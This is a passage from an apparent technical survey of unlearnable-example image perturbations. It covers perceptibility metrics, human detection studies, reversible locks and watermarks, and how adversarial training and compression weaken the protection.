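The first six perturbations all stay within 8/255, but they differ greatly in how much of that limit they use. Targeted adversarial noise typically changes a value by half the limit. The noise from *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* changes almost every value by the full limit, probably because the method moves values in steps of 8/255. Its squared error is nearly four times that of the targeted adversarial noise, although a paper would list both under the same ε.

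Meng and colleagues conclude from their scores that deep hiding gives better image quality. It scores 0.39 dB higher than targeted adversarial noise, a difference of 0.2 of a colour level per value, which hardly anyone could see.

The synthetic noise's low score may reflect how strongly the noise was applied more than the method itself. Meng and colleagues list this noise with an L2 length of 1, which would give almost 52 dB on a 224×224 image. The reported 23.59 dB corresponds to a length of about 26, so they must have applied the noise much more strongly on ImageNet than their list suggests.

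### SSIM and LPIPS

PSNR takes no account of where in the picture the changes fall. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images window by window and averages the results. For a window $x$ and its altered version $x'$, with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xx'}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2}.$$

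The first factor compares brightness and the second compares contrast and structure. The constants, usually about 6.5 and 58.5, keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero.

Suppose noise moves every value up or down by 8, independently of the picture. The average brightness stays the same, so the first factor is 1, and the variance grows by 64. In a patch of uniform sky, SSIM is 58.5/122.5, or 0.48. In a patch of leaves with a standard deviation of 50, it is 5058.5/5122.5, or 0.99. PSNR is 30.1 dB for both patches. SSIM is closer than PSNR to what a viewer sees here, because grain is easier to notice against a plain sky than among leaves. This may explain why neural tangent noise has an SSIM of 0.98 and the noise from *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* only 0.95, even though their PSNRs are equal.

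LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) uses a neural network to measure how similar two images look. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced it on the grounds that PSNR and SSIM are too simple to capture many nuances of human perception. *AEROBLADE* (2024) explains how it is computed.

1. Pass both images through a network trained to classify ImageNet, and record the activations at several layers.
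2. Multiply each channel of the activations by a learned weight.
3. At each position in each layer, measure the difference between the two images' activations.
4. Average the differences over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

Identical images have an LPIPS score of 0. The weights come from a large collection of human similarity judgements, and deep features agreed with those judgements much better than the older scores did. LPIPS may still be misleading for unlearnable examples, because they are designed to disturb a classifier's features, and LPIPS could register a change that no person would notice.

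*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* uses the rule of thumb that a PSNR above 30 dB and an SSIM above 0.95 indicate high quality, and finds that nearly all methods pass. But any perturbation within 8/255 meets the PSNR threshold, however visible it is.

### Can people see a change of 8/255?

The belief that people cannot see perturbations of 8/255 rests mostly on citations of earlier work. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* describes 8/255 as "commonly considered imperceptible" and cites Huang and colleagues, who relied on earlier work on adversarial examples. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) calls imperceptibility a key criterion for unlearnable examples, but supports it only with the customary limit and some sample pictures. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* concludes from its own sample pictures that 8/255 does not guarantee invisibility, and uses 4/255 instead.

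There seems to be no published study in which viewers judged unlearnable examples. The nearest evidence is from *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), which studied images altered by test-time attacks and backdoors. Computer science students completed 1,526 questionnaires, each with 20 images or pairs of images. One group saw each altered image next to its original, a second saw three unaltered images from the same dataset for reference, and a third saw no reference.

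When viewers compared images side by side, they noticed noise from test-time attacks in 62.0% of pairs on average, and they reported a difference in 5.2% of identical pairs. With only the reference images, they flagged 49.4% of the noisy images and 12.5% of the unaltered ones. The default perturbation budget was 8/255, which Liu and colleagues conclude is too strong to go unnoticed when applied over the whole image.

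The average of 62.0% includes Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works instead of using up a budget. It had a PSNR of 44.3 dB, and viewers noticed it in only 23.3% of pairs. The other eight noise attacks average about 67%. One of them, the one-step method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had a PSNR of 30.4 dB, about the same as neural tangent noise and the noise from *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*. Viewers would probably notice those two about as often as the one-step method's noise. Error-minimising and targeted adversarial noise are fainter than most of the attacks in the study, so the result is weaker evidence of how often viewers would notice them.

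The test conditions also made the noise easier to detect than it would be on a social network, because Liu and colleagues enlarged the small images fourfold and told people to look for alterations. The same perturbation budget can be invisible in some photographs and obvious in others. The noise was harder to notice in the detailed ImageNet photographs, and easy to notice against a clean background such as a blue sky or a white wall.

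Liu and colleagues also compared 24 automatic measures with their viewers' answers. The table shows how well four of them ranked the attacks by how often people noticed them, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. (Signs are omitted.)

| Measure | All attacks, original alongside | All attacks, reference images | All attacks, no reference | Noise attacks only, reference images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
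| L∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

L∞, the norm that most protectors use to keep their noise invisible, was almost useless for ranking kinds of noise by visibility. This is partly because most of the noise attacks had the same limit and so nearly the same L∞ norm, but it also confirms that two perturbations with the same ε can differ a lot in visibility. The other three measures did well on noise, even LPIPS, despite the worry about its classifier. None of them did well across all attacks when viewers had no original for comparison.

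An Instagram filter that Liu and colleagues used as a backdoor trigger had a PSNR of 12.6 dB, far lower than CUDA's. Viewers noticed the filter 98.6% of the time when they saw the filtered images next to the originals, but only 33% to 39% of the time without them. An image with a large change can pass as an ordinary photograph if the change looks like something a photographer might do. People who see a picture online rarely have the original, so a large perturbation of this kind may bother them less than a small grainy one. It might still bother the person in the picture, who knows the real colours of their clothes.

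### Norms and tolerance

Objections to Lp norms as a measure of what people see predate unlearnable examples. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter examined the suitability of these norms in a 2018 paper. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), which cites that paper, uses human judgement in the search for a perturbation and compares the results with those from a limit on the L1 norm (the sum of all absolute changes).

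Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows that a handwritten digit can be closer in L0, L1 and L2 distance to a digit of another class, such as a 4 to a 9, than to a noisy copy of itself. PSNR is L2 on another scale, so it has the same defect. L∞ handles this example better, which helps to explain its popularity. But Goodfellow's concern is whether a changed image should keep its label, and a photograph of a frog can keep its label and still look bad.

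Some deliberate changes to images seem to be invisible. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a test in which 20 people, who had been told what backdoor triggers usually look like, tried to pick the one altered image out of each group of five. They were wrong almost 80% of the time, about the same as guessing. Availability poisoning is harder than planting a backdoor trigger, though, because the perturbation has to outweigh the content of every training image. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) observes that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against robust networks.

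People may accept changes to their images even when they notice them. *Glaze* (2023) describes a tool that perturbs artworks so that image generators cannot learn to copy the artist's style. Of 1,156 artists in its survey, over 92% found the changes small enough not to disrupt the value of their art, and over 88% wanted to use the tool. The survey measured tolerance, which is arguably the right thing for a protector to measure. The results may not carry over to classifiers, because the perturbations serve a different purpose and artists who fear imitation have a strong reason to accept some added texture, while someone posting a family photograph may tolerate less.

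### Why permission does not help a trainer

The perturbation affects training in the same way whether the trainer scraped the images or paid for them. If a hospital perturbs its scans to protect them and then licenses those copies to a research group, the group cannot train a useful model on them.

Lowering the perturbation budget ε does little to help licensed trainers, and any budget small enough to preserve their models' accuracy would also preserve the accuracy of a scraper's. In *Reversible Unlearnable Examples*, five networks averaged 72.78% accuracy on a 100-class ImageNet subset when trained on the original images. When trained on protected images, they averaged 6.76% at 4/255, 3.77% at 8/255 and 1.60% at 16/255. The smallest of these budgets lowered accuracy by 66 points, and the largest lowered it by only five more.

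The simplest solution is to send licensed trainers the original images, which requires a second copy of the data and a secure way to transfer it. The social media company imagined by Fowl and colleagues would have kept the originals anyway. With removable perturbations, the company could share a secret much smaller than the dataset instead. Everyone can download the protected images, but only those with the secret can restore them.

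The secret is as large as the data with sample-wise noise, which is 154 million numbers for CIFAR-10, but only 30,720 numbers with class-wise noise. Class-wise noise shrinks the secret by a factor equal to the number of images per class, which is large for a big dataset and modest for a personal album.

### The learnability lock

Peng and Chen (2022), in *Learnability Lock*, point out that if all images in a class share one pattern and one original becomes public, anyone can subtract it from its protected version to obtain the pattern for the whole class. They therefore give each class an invertible function instead of a fixed pattern, so that the perturbation also depends on the image. The function's parameters serve as the key for reversing the perturbation.

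Their linear lock scales and shifts every colour value separately. With colour values between 0 and 1, locking and unlocking an image of class $y$ are

$$x'=w^{(y)}\odot x+b^{(y)},\qquad x=\frac{x'-b^{(y)}}{w^{(y)}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies value by value and the division works in the same way. Each weight in $w$ stays within ε/2 of 1, and each shift in $b$ within ε/2 of 0. The total change is then at most ε for a white value and ε/2 for a black one. To find the parameters, Peng and Chen alternate between training a surrogate and adjusting $w$ and $b$ to lower its loss, much as Huang and colleagues do for error-minimising noise.

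Their second lock adds the output of a small convolutional network $h$:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\tanh\big(h^{(y)}(x)\big).$$

The tanh function keeps the change within ε. No formula inverts this lock, so the licensed trainer starts with the locked image as a guess, computes the perturbation for that guess, subtracts it from the locked image, and repeats with the improved guess. Five rounds are enough. For CIFAR-10, the linear key has 61,440 numbers and the convolutional key has about 30,000. The linear key grows with image resolution, while the owner can choose the size of the convolutional key.

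The table shows ResNet-18's clean test accuracy. Peng and Chen used 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 16/255 on ten ImageNet classes.

| Lock | Dataset | Trained on originals | Trained on locked images | Trained on unlocked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | CIFAR-10 | 91.60% | 12.38% | 90.66% |
| Linear | CIFAR-100 | 68.46% | 8.58% | 67.16% |
| Linear | ImageNet, 10 classes | 81.57% | 9.97% | 81.90% |
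| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 91.02% | 16.60% | 91.95% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 69.27% | 8.92% | 68.93% |
| Convolutional | ImageNet, 10 classes | 82.83% | 12.20% | 81.70% |

Unlocking restores nearly all the accuracy. A small loss can remain where locking pushed a pixel value past black or white and clipping cut it off.

Peng and Chen also tried to unlock CIFAR-10 with a key made for a different lock on the same images, and accuracy stayed between 11% and 20%. An owner can therefore give each client a separately locked copy, and one leaked key will not open the others. (Two of the four figures match, to the last digit, results of a different experiment in the paper, so they may be copying errors.)

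Peng and Chen argue that a single pair of original and locked images does not reveal the key. This is true of the linear lock, because one pair gives one equation per colour value for two unknowns. But two pairs from the same class give two equations, and

$$w=\frac{x_1'-x_2'}{x_1-x_2},\qquad b=x_1'-w\,x_1$$

solves them wherever the two originals differ. Rounding makes the answer imprecise, so an attacker would want more than two pairs, but probably not many. The convolutional lock should hold out longer, since its parameters do not follow from such a simple calculation.

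### A shared pattern and a watermark

*Reversible Unlearnable Examples* again uses a fixed pattern for each class. The method computes a perturbation for every image, averages these within each class, and adds the average $\eta_c$ to all images of class $c$. A licensed trainer receives the patterns over a secure channel and subtracts them, using each image's label to choose the right one. Averaging reduces the visible distortion because values at the limit in one image's perturbation partly cancel those in another. On the ImageNet subset, PSNR was 41.25 dB at a limit of 4/255, 35.54 dB at 8/255 and 30.74 dB at 16/255, each at least 5 dB above the floor for that limit.

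After subtraction, the five networks averaged 72.23%, 71.92% and 71.34% accuracy at the three budgets, close to the 72.78% they reached with the original images. The size of the perturbation therefore makes little difference to a licensed trainer who has the secret. But a removable perturbation can still be highly visible. An earlier erasable method, GEAA, scored 9.23 dB in the same comparison, which corresponds to a typical change of 88 levels out of 255. GEAA also gave weaker protection, leaving average accuracy at 42.35%, and accuracy recovered to only 66.66% after removal.

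Subtracting the perturbation works as intended only if the file arrives as the owner sent it. This is realistic for cloud storage, the paper's intended setting, but many websites compress pictures again. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression at quality 75 changes pixel values by about six levels on average, more than the perturbation's four. If compression has weakened the pattern, subtracting it at full strength could leave a faint negative of it in every image of the class, which might again act as a shortcut.

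Keeping the patterns secret is the more serious problem. All licensed trainers hold the same patterns, so one careless or dishonest trainer can leave the entire dataset unprotected by leaking them, and the owner can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. An unlicensed trainer may not even need a leak, because orthogonal projection undid almost all the damage from class-wise error-minimising noise without any secret information, and the reversible noise has the same structure.

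The scheme therefore adds a watermark, a hidden message that identifies the owner and stays in the image after the perturbation is gone. The watermark lets the owner prove where leaked images came from, though it can't stop anyone from training on them. The perturbation and watermark interfere with each other because both are faint changes to the same colour values. When the researchers simply put an unlearnable perturbation on top of a watermark, the bit error rate (the share of the message's bits that the decoder gets wrong) rose from 0.39% to 7.51%. In a 64-bit message, that is a rise from one wrong bit in every four images to almost five per image.

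Putting the watermark in one half of each CIFAR-10 image and the perturbation in the other removed most of the protection, raising average classifier accuracy from 11.45% to 43.73%. The researchers instead trained a second watermark reader on perturbed images and ran both readers on every image, accepting the watermark if either found the right message. On the ImageNet subset, with a perturbation size of 4/255, the error rate was then 0.16% with the perturbation and 0.22% without it.

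The watermark also degrades the images. The effect is tiny in large images, where the watermark alone leaves a PSNR of about 48 dB. A CIFAR-10 image has much less room for a message, even one of 32 bits, and the watermark alone lowers its PSNR to 38.27 dB. Adding the perturbation lowers it to 34.69 dB, below the 36.1 dB that a perturbation budget of 4/255 would guarantee on its own. The watermark accounts for nearly half of the combined squared error.

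## How large must the perturbation be to survive adversarial training and compression?

A perturbation survives adversarial training only if its budget is clearly larger than the radius within which the trainer alters the images. For the best-studied methods, it must be about twice as large. Size matters less against compression and other processing that takes little compute, which removes some patterns and leaves others of the same size almost intact. A budget of 2/255 could be enough against a trainer who used the images as they were, but countermeasures can force the protector up to 16/255, which guarantees a PSNR of only 24 dB.

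### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues developed adversarial training to make networks withstand test-time attacks. Each training step has two parts.

1. Hold the network fixed. For each training image, search for the change within a radius $r$ that raises the loss most, usually with several signed-gradient steps.
2. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on these altered images.

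If $x_i+\delta_i$ is the image the protector published and $\gamma_i$ is the trainer's own alteration, the trainer is solving

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\gamma_i\|\le r} L(F(x_i+\delta_i+\gamma_i;\theta),\,y_i).$$

If the protector changed no colour value by more than ε and the trainer's radius is at least ε, the original photograph is one of the versions that the trainer's search can reach. A network that correctly labels every version within the radius therefore also labels the original correctly, although the trainer never sees it.

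Tao and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They measure how far the perturbed data lie from the clean data by pairing each original with a perturbed image, choosing the pairs so that the largest distance within any pair is as small as possible. That largest distance is called the ∞-Wasserstein distance. If it is at most $r$, then for any classifier $f$

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim\widehat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\|x''-x'\|\le r}L(f(x''),y)\Big],$$

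where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean images and $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}$ that of perturbed ones. The left side is the loss on clean images, and the right side is the loss that adversarial training minimises. The proof is short: each original lies within $r$ of its perturbed partner, so its loss cannot exceed the worst loss in that neighbourhood.

The theorem holds for any distance measure, provided that the trainer's radius uses the same one and the protector leaves the labels unchanged. It concerns whole distributions, so the trainer also needs a network that does as well on new images as on the training set. It doesn't guarantee that the adversarial loss will be low. But when the radius covers the budget, a low adversarial loss that carries over to new images guarantees a low clean loss. This rules out the usual poisoning failure, in which a shortcut brings the training loss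 close to zero while the network fails on clean images.

In Tao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the poisoning noise and the adversarial training radius were both 8/255. Adversarial training raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 15.76% to 82.84% on data poisoned with DeepConfuse noise, and from 10.12% to 84.57% on data poisoned with random class-wise patterns. Adversarial training on clean images gave 85.18%, so the defense removed nearly all the harm from poisoning. Training with random noise of the same size, instead of worst-case changes, hardly helped against DeepConfuse, where accuracy was 17.10%. Ordinary training on clean images gave 94.62%, over nine points more than adversarial training on the same images.

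### How the trainer's radius changes the result

Adversarial training doesn't need a radius as large as the poison's perturbation budget to counter the poison. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) kept the noise on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and varied the radius used in adversarial training.

| Trainer's radius | Sixteen coloured blocks, class-wise | Error-minimising, sample-wise | Robust error-minimising |
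|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.86% | 10.09% | 25.30% |
| 1/255 | 24.32% | 10.01% | 24.92% |
| 2/255 | 29.57% | 10.13% | 28.50% |
| 3/255 | 50.09% | 18.64% | 33.74% |
| 4/255 | 72.13% | 69.92% | 46.01% |
| 6/255 | 77.03% | 76.53% | 76.69% |
| 8/255 | 72.65% | 72.13% | 72.19% |
| 12/255 | 67.65% | 67.23% | 63.16% |
| 16/255 | 62.78% | 61.70% | 53.34% |

Accuracy rises because the trainer's search can cancel part of the noise. A radius of 4/255 can halve a shift of 8/255, and a radius of 6/255 can cut it to a quarter. Once the remainder is too unreliable to lower the adversarial loss much, the network has to learn the image content. For error-minimising noise, this happens quite suddenly between 3/255 and 4/255.

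The decline after 6/255 comes from adversarial training itself, not from anything the protector does. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore any feature that a change within the radius could flip, including some that help identify the subject. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the resulting loss of accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls from 94.66% to 89.51% at a radius of 4/255 and to 84.79% at 8/255. On a 100-class ImageNet subset, it falls from 80.66% to 66.62% and then to 53.12% at the same radii.

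Zhu, Yu and Gao left out the usual random shifts and mirroring to test their theory more cleanly. When training includes them, error-minimising noise fails at a smaller adversarial training radius. Fu and colleagues measured 71.43% accuracy at a radius of 2/255 and 87.71% at 3/255. The second figure is only about three points below what the same training achieves on clean images, so a realistic trainer can defeat noise of 8/255 with a radius less than half as large.

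### A theory of the required gap

Zhu, Yu and Gao ask when a linear classifier can still separate the perturbed images by class, including every version within the trainer's radius. If it can, the shortcut remains available during adversarial training. They prove that if a budget of $g$ is enough to make the images linearly separable, then some perturbation with a budget of $r+g$ keeps them separable against a trainer with radius $r$. The protector uses $r$ of the budget to offset the trainer's alterations and the remaining $g$ to create the shortcut.

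On CIFAR-10, they found that $g=8/255$ is enough. They gave each class a random pattern of +8/255 and −8/255 and used those patterns as the weights of a linear classifier, which labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 perturbed images correctly. The rule therefore requires a perturbation of 16/255 to survive adversarial training with a radius of 8/255. This agrees with a result for "inducing noise", which Wang, Wang and Wang designed in 2021 to mislead adversarial training. According to Zhu, Yu and Gao, this noise survived training with a radius of 8/255 when its budget was 16/255.

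A sufficient gap should shrink as images grow, because it scales with $\sqrt{\log(NC)/d}$, where $N$ is the number of images, $C$ the number of classes and $d$ the number of colour values. At 224×224 pixels, the gap is roughly a seventh of its size on CIFAR-10. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable pattern exists, and a pattern that a linear classifier can detect may not survive random shifts.

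Another of their theorems says that a budget of four times the radius is enough. The researchers see it confirmed at a radius of 2/255, where noise of 8/255 kept accuracy below 30%. But the theorem applies only if

$$e^{-dr^2/8}+e^{-d/50}\le\frac{1}{2NC}.$$

CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values per image, 50,000 images and ten classes, so this condition requires a radius of at least 48/255. The experimental result agrees with the theorem's conclusion but does not follow from the theorem. For 224×224 images, a radius of about 8/255 meets the condition.

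Separability is also a matter of degree, and noise of 2/255 can increase it substantially. With error-minimising noise of that size, a linear classifier fitted 93.15% of the images, compared with 46.53% of the clean ones. This weakens the researchers' explanation for the recovery at 6/255, which is that the remaining 2/255 cannot make the images separable. FUSE also brought accuracy down to 11% with a budget of 2/255 under ordinary training, so a remainder of that size can still be harmful if the protector designs for it. Some noise works without making the images separable. Autoregressive noise does, and so does robust error-minimising noise, with which a linear classifier never fitted more than 78.49% of the images.

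The same property makes the noise easy to detect. A network with only two layers fitted 57.33% of the clean CIFAR-10 images but at least 97.5% of the images with any of six kinds of noise. The researchers flag a dataset when the network fits more than 70% of it. A second test subtracts 0.5 from every colour value before training, which leaves a network unable to learn much from the photographs but still able to learn the noise. With 60% of the images perturbed, this test still flagged all five kinds of noise tested, with scores between 73% and 79%. With 40% perturbed, it missed three of them, including robust error-minimising noise, which scored 60.92%. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute and lowers accuracy on clean data, so a trainer who can test for noise needs to use it only when noise is present.

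### Noise designed for adversarial training

Error-minimising noise lowers the ordinary training loss, but adversarial training raises it again. Fu and colleagues therefore include the trainer's search in their calculation. Their robust error-minimising noise solves

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{\|\gamma_i\|\le s}\ L(F(x_i+\delta_i+\gamma_i;\theta),\,y_i),$$

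where $s$ is the radius that the protector expects the trainer to use. The protector looks for noise that keeps the loss low even after the worst change within $s$. The expected radius has to be smaller than the budget. Otherwise the inner search could choose $\gamma_i=-\delta_i$ and restore the photograph, so no noise could push the loss below that of the original. This is Tao and colleagues' argument seen from the protector's side.

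One round of the procedure runs as follows.

1. Add the current noise to a batch of images and apply several random crops and reflections.
2. For each version, find the change within $s$ that raises the surrogate's loss most.
3. Average the resulting gradients, move the noise in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip it to ε. Repeat this ten times on CIFAR-10.
4. Train the surrogate for one step on perturbed images that have undergone the same kind of attack.

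The random crops are essential. When noise was made for a radius of 2/255 and the model was adversarially trained at that radius, accuracy was 25.41% with the crops and 91.69% without them. The nested searches make the method slow. It took 22.6 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.4 hours for error-minimising noise.

Liu, Xu and colleagues found in *Stable Unlearnable Example* that the adversarial search in the noise update (steps 2 and 3) weakened the protection. Removing it there but keeping it in the surrogate's training lowered accuracy from 46.72% to 37.90% and cut the computation from 22 hours to six. Removing it from the surrogate's training instead raised accuracy to 88.28%, so the protection evidently comes from adversarially training the surrogate. Their stable error-minimising noise replaces the search in the noise update with random changes of the same maximum size, and it lowered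 accuracy to about 30%.

The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last two columns use noise made for the radius in that row. Under ordinary training, all five kinds of noise reduce accuracy to between 13% and 23%.

| Trainer's radius | Clean images | Error-minimising | Targeted adversarial | Neural tangent | Robust error-minimising | Stable error-minimising |
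|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 92.16% | 41.53% | 14.28% | 12.16% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 90.53% | 85.13% | 25.41% | 11.49% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 89.55% | 89.41% | 30.85% | 20.91% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 88.02% | 88.96% | 48.16% | 31.92% |

Targeted adversarial noise fails at the smallest adversarial training radius tested. It consists of features that influence an ordinary network but that tiny changes can flip, and adversarial training suppresses such features. Robust and stable noise remain effective at much larger radii, but they also weaken as the radius approaches half the noise budget.

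The protector also has to guess the radius the trainer will use for adversarial training. When the trainer used 4/255, robust noise made for 1/255 left accuracy at 86.34%. Stable noise made for 1/255 left it at 67.52%, more than twice the 31.92% for stable noise made for the correct radius, although Liu, Xu and colleagues describe the loss from mismatched radii as slight. Accuracy was 35.63% with stable noise made for 2/255 and 62.09% with stable noise made for 3/255, an irregular pattern that suggests considerable variation between runs.

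Changing the network can help the trainer as much as changing the radius. With a radius of 4/255, DenseNet-121 reached 83.27% accuracy when trained on clean images and 81.48% when trained on images with robust noise, a drop of less than two points. Stable noise protected the images only slightly better, lowering accuracy to 77.85%. Both types of noise were generated with a ResNet-18 surrogate, and Fu and colleagues do not explain why DenseNet-121 is an exception. DenseNet-121 is less accurate than ResNet-18 on clean images, but a trainer who suspects that the data is protected would readily accept the lower accuracy.

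Robust noise is also less useful to someone protecting only their own images than results on fully perturbed datasets suggest. Fu and colleagues perturbed 80% of CIFAR-10 with noise designed to withstand adversarial training at a radius of 4/255. When the trainer used a radius of 2/255, the mixture of clean and perturbed images gave 82.98% accuracy, slightly less than the 83.37% from the clean images alone, so the perturbed images contributed nothing. At 4/255, however, adding the supposedly protected images raised accuracy from 79.41% to 88.09%.

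Protection worked better in a small face-recognition test by Liu, Xu and colleagues, which used 1,020 training photographs of ten people. Stable noise kept accuracy between 7% and 11% at every adversarial-training radius from 1/255 to 4/255, and even ordinary error-minimising noise kept it below 20%. Training on clean photographs gave 63.33% at the smallest radius and 50.56% at the largest. With only 180 test photographs, differences of a few points mean little, but the failure of adversarial training against ordinary noise is too large to be chance. With only about a hundred pictures of each person, faces may be harder to learn than the shortcuts in the noise.

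*Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes earlier robust methods as giving limited protection. It reverses the order of the nested optimization problems to min-max-min. The outer two levels simulate the training of the poisoned model, and the innermost level produces the noise.

### What 16/255 achieves

Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 changed little under ordinary training, but it can determine whether the protection works at all under adversarial training. Fu and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 tests at 16/255. The robust noise in this table is the version made for a radius of 8/255.

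| Trainer's radius | Clean images | Error-minimising | Targeted adversarial | Neural tangent | Robust error-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66% | 16.84% | 11.29% | 10.91% | 24.08% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 22.46% | 78.01% | 19.96% | 26.30% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 41.95% | 87.60% | 32.80% | 28.31% |
| 6/255 | 86.90% | 52.13% | 85.44% | 60.64% | 31.50% |
| 8/255 | 84.79% | 64.71% | 82.56% | 74.50% | 36.37% |

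At an adversarial training radius of 4/255, the larger perturbation budget lowers accuracy from 88.62% to 41.95% for error-minimising noise and from 88.96% to 32.80% for neural tangent noise. It makes almost no difference for targeted adversarial noise. The extra size helps only if adversarial training has trouble removing the pattern.

The same pattern is stronger on the ImageNet subset, where doubling the budget to 16/255 barely helped without a better noise design. Under adversarial training with a radius of 2/255, error-minimising noise of that size left accuracy at 70.94%, close to the 72.52% for clean images. Robust noise with the same budget reduced it to 14.74%, or to 5.66% when the protector prepared for a radius of 4/255 instead of 8/255.

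Fu and colleagues compared several values of the expected radius $s$ and got the most consistent protection by setting it to half the budget. In practice, this means the budget must be twice the trainer's radius. At a radius of 8/255, this halving rule and the gap rule both give a budget of 16/255. At 4/255, the halving rule gives 8/255 and the gap rule 12/255. The stronger protection in the table above suggests that a budget of 8/255 is rather small for that radius. Under either rule, if the trainer raises the radius by 4/255, the protector must raise the budget for every image by at least 4/255.

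The trainer cannot raise the radius indefinitely, because adversarial training at 8/255 on the ImageNet subset lowers accuracy by more than 27 points even when the images carry no protective noise. Noise that forces the trainer to use that radius therefore does substantial damage, though much less than under ordinary training, where accuracy collapses.

Noise of 16/255 can be defeated without adversarial training at an equally large radius. Fu and colleagues smoothed the images with a 3×3 averaging filter before adversarial training at 8/255. Accuracy with robust noise rose from 36.37% to 68.70%, compared with 74.74% for clean images treated in the same way. Neither the filter nor the adversarial training works alone against this noise. The combination is much less effective when the training radius is 2/255. The same filter then left accuracy at 28.60% with robust noise and, in Liu, Xu and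 colleagues' test, at 23.93% with stable noise.

### Using another norm

The trainer may also measure the radius in a different norm from the protector. Noise of 16/255 can have an L2 length of up to 3.48 on a CIFAR-10 image. When Fu and colleagues trained with an L2 radius of 100/255, or about 0.39, accuracy rose to 82.55% for error-minimising noise and 62.76% for robust noise. Tao and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee this recovery, because the radius is only about a ninth of the noise's maximum L2 length. The trainer also gives up less accuracy on clean data, since training on clean images with this radius still gave 89.91%. Against robust noise, the L2 radius gave far higher accuracy than an L∞ radius of 8/255.

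Noise with an L2 budget behaves similarly. Tao and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 within an L2 length of 0.5 and varied the radius used in adversarial training. The best radius was about 0.4 for optimised class-wise noise, about 0.25 for noise computed separately for each image, and only about 0.1 for random class-wise patterns. Autoregressive noise, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed for an L2 length of 1, is no more resistant to adversarial training. In Zhu, Yu and Gao's comparison, a network trained on this noise reached 17.18% accuracy under ordinary training and 85.25% under the best variant of adversarial training. The noise follows a rule that networks recognise easily, but this helps only if the trainer leaves neighbouring pixels unchanged.

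A one-pixel shortcut can change a colour value by up to 255/255. Adversarial training cannot undo a change that large at any practical L∞ radius, so the trainer needs another method to remove it.

### Greyscale and JPEG

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) compresses the training images instead of searching for worst-case changes. It tests 12 kinds of noise and finds that all are vulnerable to compression, which restores average accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.73%. It mainly uses conversion to greyscale and strong JPEG compression, which remove different patterns.

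Greyscale replaces the three colour values with one weighted average, 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. If the noise raises red and blue by 8 and lowers green by 8, the average changes by only 1.4. If it raises all three by 8, the average also rises by 8. Greyscale therefore removes most of a coloured pattern but keeps patterns of light and dark. Doubling the budget to 16 would increase the coloured pattern's effect on the average to only 2.8.

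JPEG works on frequencies. As *Shield* (2018) explains, it separates brightness from colour, expresses small blocks of the image as frequencies, and rounds the result according to a table. The rounding is coarser for high frequencies because people notice them less. The standard brightness table at quality 10, a very low setting, shows how much this matters for noise:

- A uniform brightness shift of 8 levels across an 8×8 block changes the block's lowest coefficient by 64. JPEG rounds this coefficient in steps of 80, so the shift alters the stored value about four times in five.
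- The finest chequered pattern changes its coefficient by at most 53 at 8/255 and 105 at 16/255. JPEG rounds this one in steps of 255, so where the photograph has almost no detail that fine, both patterns vanish.

Whether the noise survives depends more on its spatial pattern than on the perturbation budget. Even 16/255 is too small for the finest patterns, while a broad pattern may survive at 8/255.

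*Image Shortcut Squeezing* links the shape of the noise to how much the protector's surrogate model was trained. Lightly trained surrogates, such as those used for error-minimising and DeepConfuse noise, tend to produce broad, low-frequency patterns, which greyscale conversion removes well. Fully trained surrogates produce fine, high-frequency patterns like those in targeted adversarial noise, which JPEG compression removes but greyscale conversion barely affects. A trainer who does not know the type of noise can try both and keep whichever works better on a few clean test images.

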